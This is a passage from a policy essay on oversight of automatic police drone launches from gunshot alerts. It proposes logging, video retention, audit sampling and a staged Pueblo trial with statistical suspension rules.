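Quick deletion could harm the two runners if officers stopped them, because the video may be their best evidence. In that case, the department should seal a copy that investigators can't search but the runners can request, and keep it until the time for a claim has passed. Berkeley's draft gives police at most 60 days to delete video that isn't evidence. That could be too soon in New York, where people have 90 days just to notify the city of a claim.

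Berkeley would also publish a record of each flight within 14 days, which is a reasonable deadline. A Texas law requires public reports on police drones only every two years, according to Police Chief Magazine, so a bad trigger could stay in use for a long time before anyone outside the department noticed. The public record should include the type of alert, whether a person approved the launch, what officers found and whether they stopped anyone. Brookhaven publishes the address of each incident, according to CJTTEC, but the city block would be precise enough and wouldn't identify a victim's home. Monthly totals by neighbourhood would let residents see where the needless flights occur.

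### What to record for one launch

The log has to link every police action to the alert that led to it. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated military system that keeps this kind of record. In the simulation, two drones and a ground vehicle guard a coast against an intruding drone. Radar, a radio detector and a camera must agree before the software confirms a threat, and no vehicle receives a mission until a supervisor authorises one against that particular target. Every order includes a record of the observations it was based on and who authorised it.

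The authorisation lasts 15 seconds and can't make old evidence valid again. The mission went ahead in every run when the supervisor decided within ten seconds of the first confirmation, but never when the decision came after 20 seconds, because the threat had expired. Police need minutes rather than seconds, but their permission to respond to an alert should also end with that alert.

No supervisor authorises an automatic launch, so the log should record the trigger rule, its owner, and the first person who made a decision about the alert. For the firework case, it might contain the following.

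| Entry | Firework case | What an auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Original evidence | Recording from three microphones, 21:14:00 | How old the evidence was at each later step |
| Alert | Number 4417, "multiple gunshots", 21:15:00, reviewer and software version | Who or what misjudged the sound |
| Other evidence | No 911 call, no street camera | What the city didn't know |
| Authority for launch | Trigger rule, its owner and the pilot on duty, who didn't cancel | Who answers for the flight |
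| Limits | Alert 4417 only, within 200 metres, until 21:19:00 | Whether police reused the alert for something else |
| Flight | Take-off 21:15:05, arrival 21:17:05, camera angle throughout | Whether the drone filmed on the way |
| Human takeover | Analyst's name, 21:17:20, reason for filming | Who first chose to film the runners |
| Messages | Exact words to officers, each recipient, any cancellation | How two people running became suspects |
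| Result | What officers found, any stop, date of deletion | Whether the alert was worth a flight |

The time limit starts when the sound occurs, even if the alert comes later. Borghoff and colleagues found a flaw in their own software, which stamped a combined threat report with the time the report was made rather than the time of the evidence. Camera evidence already about two seconds old could then support a threat that stayed valid for another ten seconds. If a city's software restarts the clock each time it forwards an alert, the alert may never expire.

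The simulated drones also collided in an early version because the software reissued the mission each time the sensors confirmed the threat again. Each copy had a new number, so the software treated it as a new mission and sent first one drone and then the other after the same target. Checking for the same target instead of the same number fixed the problem. Police software should compare the time and place of alerts, or a long string of firecrackers could launch every drone in the district.

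A limit is only useful if the launch software can't bypass it. In one test, faulty control software flew a drone toward a building. The drone hit the building in all ten runs when that software was also responsible for applying the safety system's veto, but stopped short in all ten when a separate program blocked the unsafe commands. A city should have a separate program enforce the camera limits and the expiry time, and write the log.

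Even a complete log doesn't show that the evidence was true. When Borghoff and colleagues fed the system forged observations of a drone that didn't exist, it declared a confirmed threat in all 20 runs. The ten missions went ahead when the supervisor, a script with a fixed answer, approved and stopped when it refused. The test therefore doesn't show whether a real person would have spotted the forgery.

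Somebody outside the police and the vendor, such as the city auditor, should compare a random sample of logs with the videos, radio recordings and stop reports. If 60 randomly chosen logs contain no serious error, probably fewer than 5% of all logs contain one. The auditor should also compare the logs with the docks' take-off records, since a sample of logs can't reveal a flight that has no log.

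### A staged trial in Pueblo

Pueblo would be a good place to test these rules because it already has the sensors and drones, and a person still approves each launch. If 40% of its roughly 141 alerts a month were for multiple gunshots, about 56 a month would qualify for automatic launch. Before starting, the city should check every microphone against the approved list of sites, a check that would have exposed Roanoke's errors.

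For the first three months, a person would still approve every launch. The software would only record what it would have done, and officers would record what they found. This period would produce about 170 qualifying alerts. If officers found casings after 25% of them, roughly what Fayetteville's results suggest, the margin of error would be about 6.5 percentage points. If real gunfire left casings 53% of the time, as it did after Fayetteville alerts that were accompanied by a 911 call, 25% would mean a precision of about 47%. The city could go ahead with automatic launches if officers found casings after at least 34 of the 170 alerts, or 20%, which would mean a precision of about 38%. The city would also use these months to test the pilots with known false alerts.

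For the next six months, the city would alternate weekly between automatic and approved launches. The two sets of weeks should otherwise be similar, so a difference in arrival times or in delays to other calls probably comes from the launch method. The council should adopt the grounds for suspension before the trial begins, because nobody will have a result to defend yet.

| What the city measures | Automatic launches stop if | Reason |
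|---|---|---|
| Casings after each 50 qualifying alerts | Officers find them 7 times or fewer | Precision has probably fallen below one in three |
| Median time saved by automatic launch | It is under 10 seconds after six months | There is too little benefit to justify the risk |
| Dispatch time for urgent 911 calls | It is over 10% longer in automatic weeks | Other people are waiting for help |
| Stops based only on an alert and its video | There is one | The city can't undo a stop |
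| Incomplete logs or videos kept too long | There are three in 12 months | The city can no longer check its own rules |

The limit of seven balances the risk of suspending a system that works properly against the risk of missing one that has got worse. If the true share of alerts with casings is still 25%, about 4.5% of batches will have seven or fewer by chance. If the share has dropped to 10%, the first batch will lead to a suspension about 88% of the time. At 56 alerts a month, each batch takes just under four weeks. Over six batches, a system that is working properly has about a one in four chance of at least one unnecessary suspension.

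Suspension should therefore cause little disruption. The city would go back to approved launches the same day, and officers would keep responding to alerts as before. NSI's *Police Policy and National Police Chief's Council* describes a similar middle step in Scotland's alarm policy, where four false calls in a year lower an alarm's priority and police stop attending only after three more.

Suppose officers find casings after only six of the 50 alerts in the fourth batch. The captain responsible for the trigger rule suspends automatic launches and discovers that the vendor updated its software two weeks earlier. The vendor reverses the update, and the city waits for another 50 qualifying alerts. It resumes automatic launches only if officers find casings after at least ten of them. If the true share of alerts after which officers find casings is 25%, the system has about an 84% chance of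 passing this test. If the share is still 10%, the chance is about 2.5%.

Permission for automatic launches should expire at the end of the nine months unless the council votes to renew it. If the vote is late, a person goes back to approving every launch.
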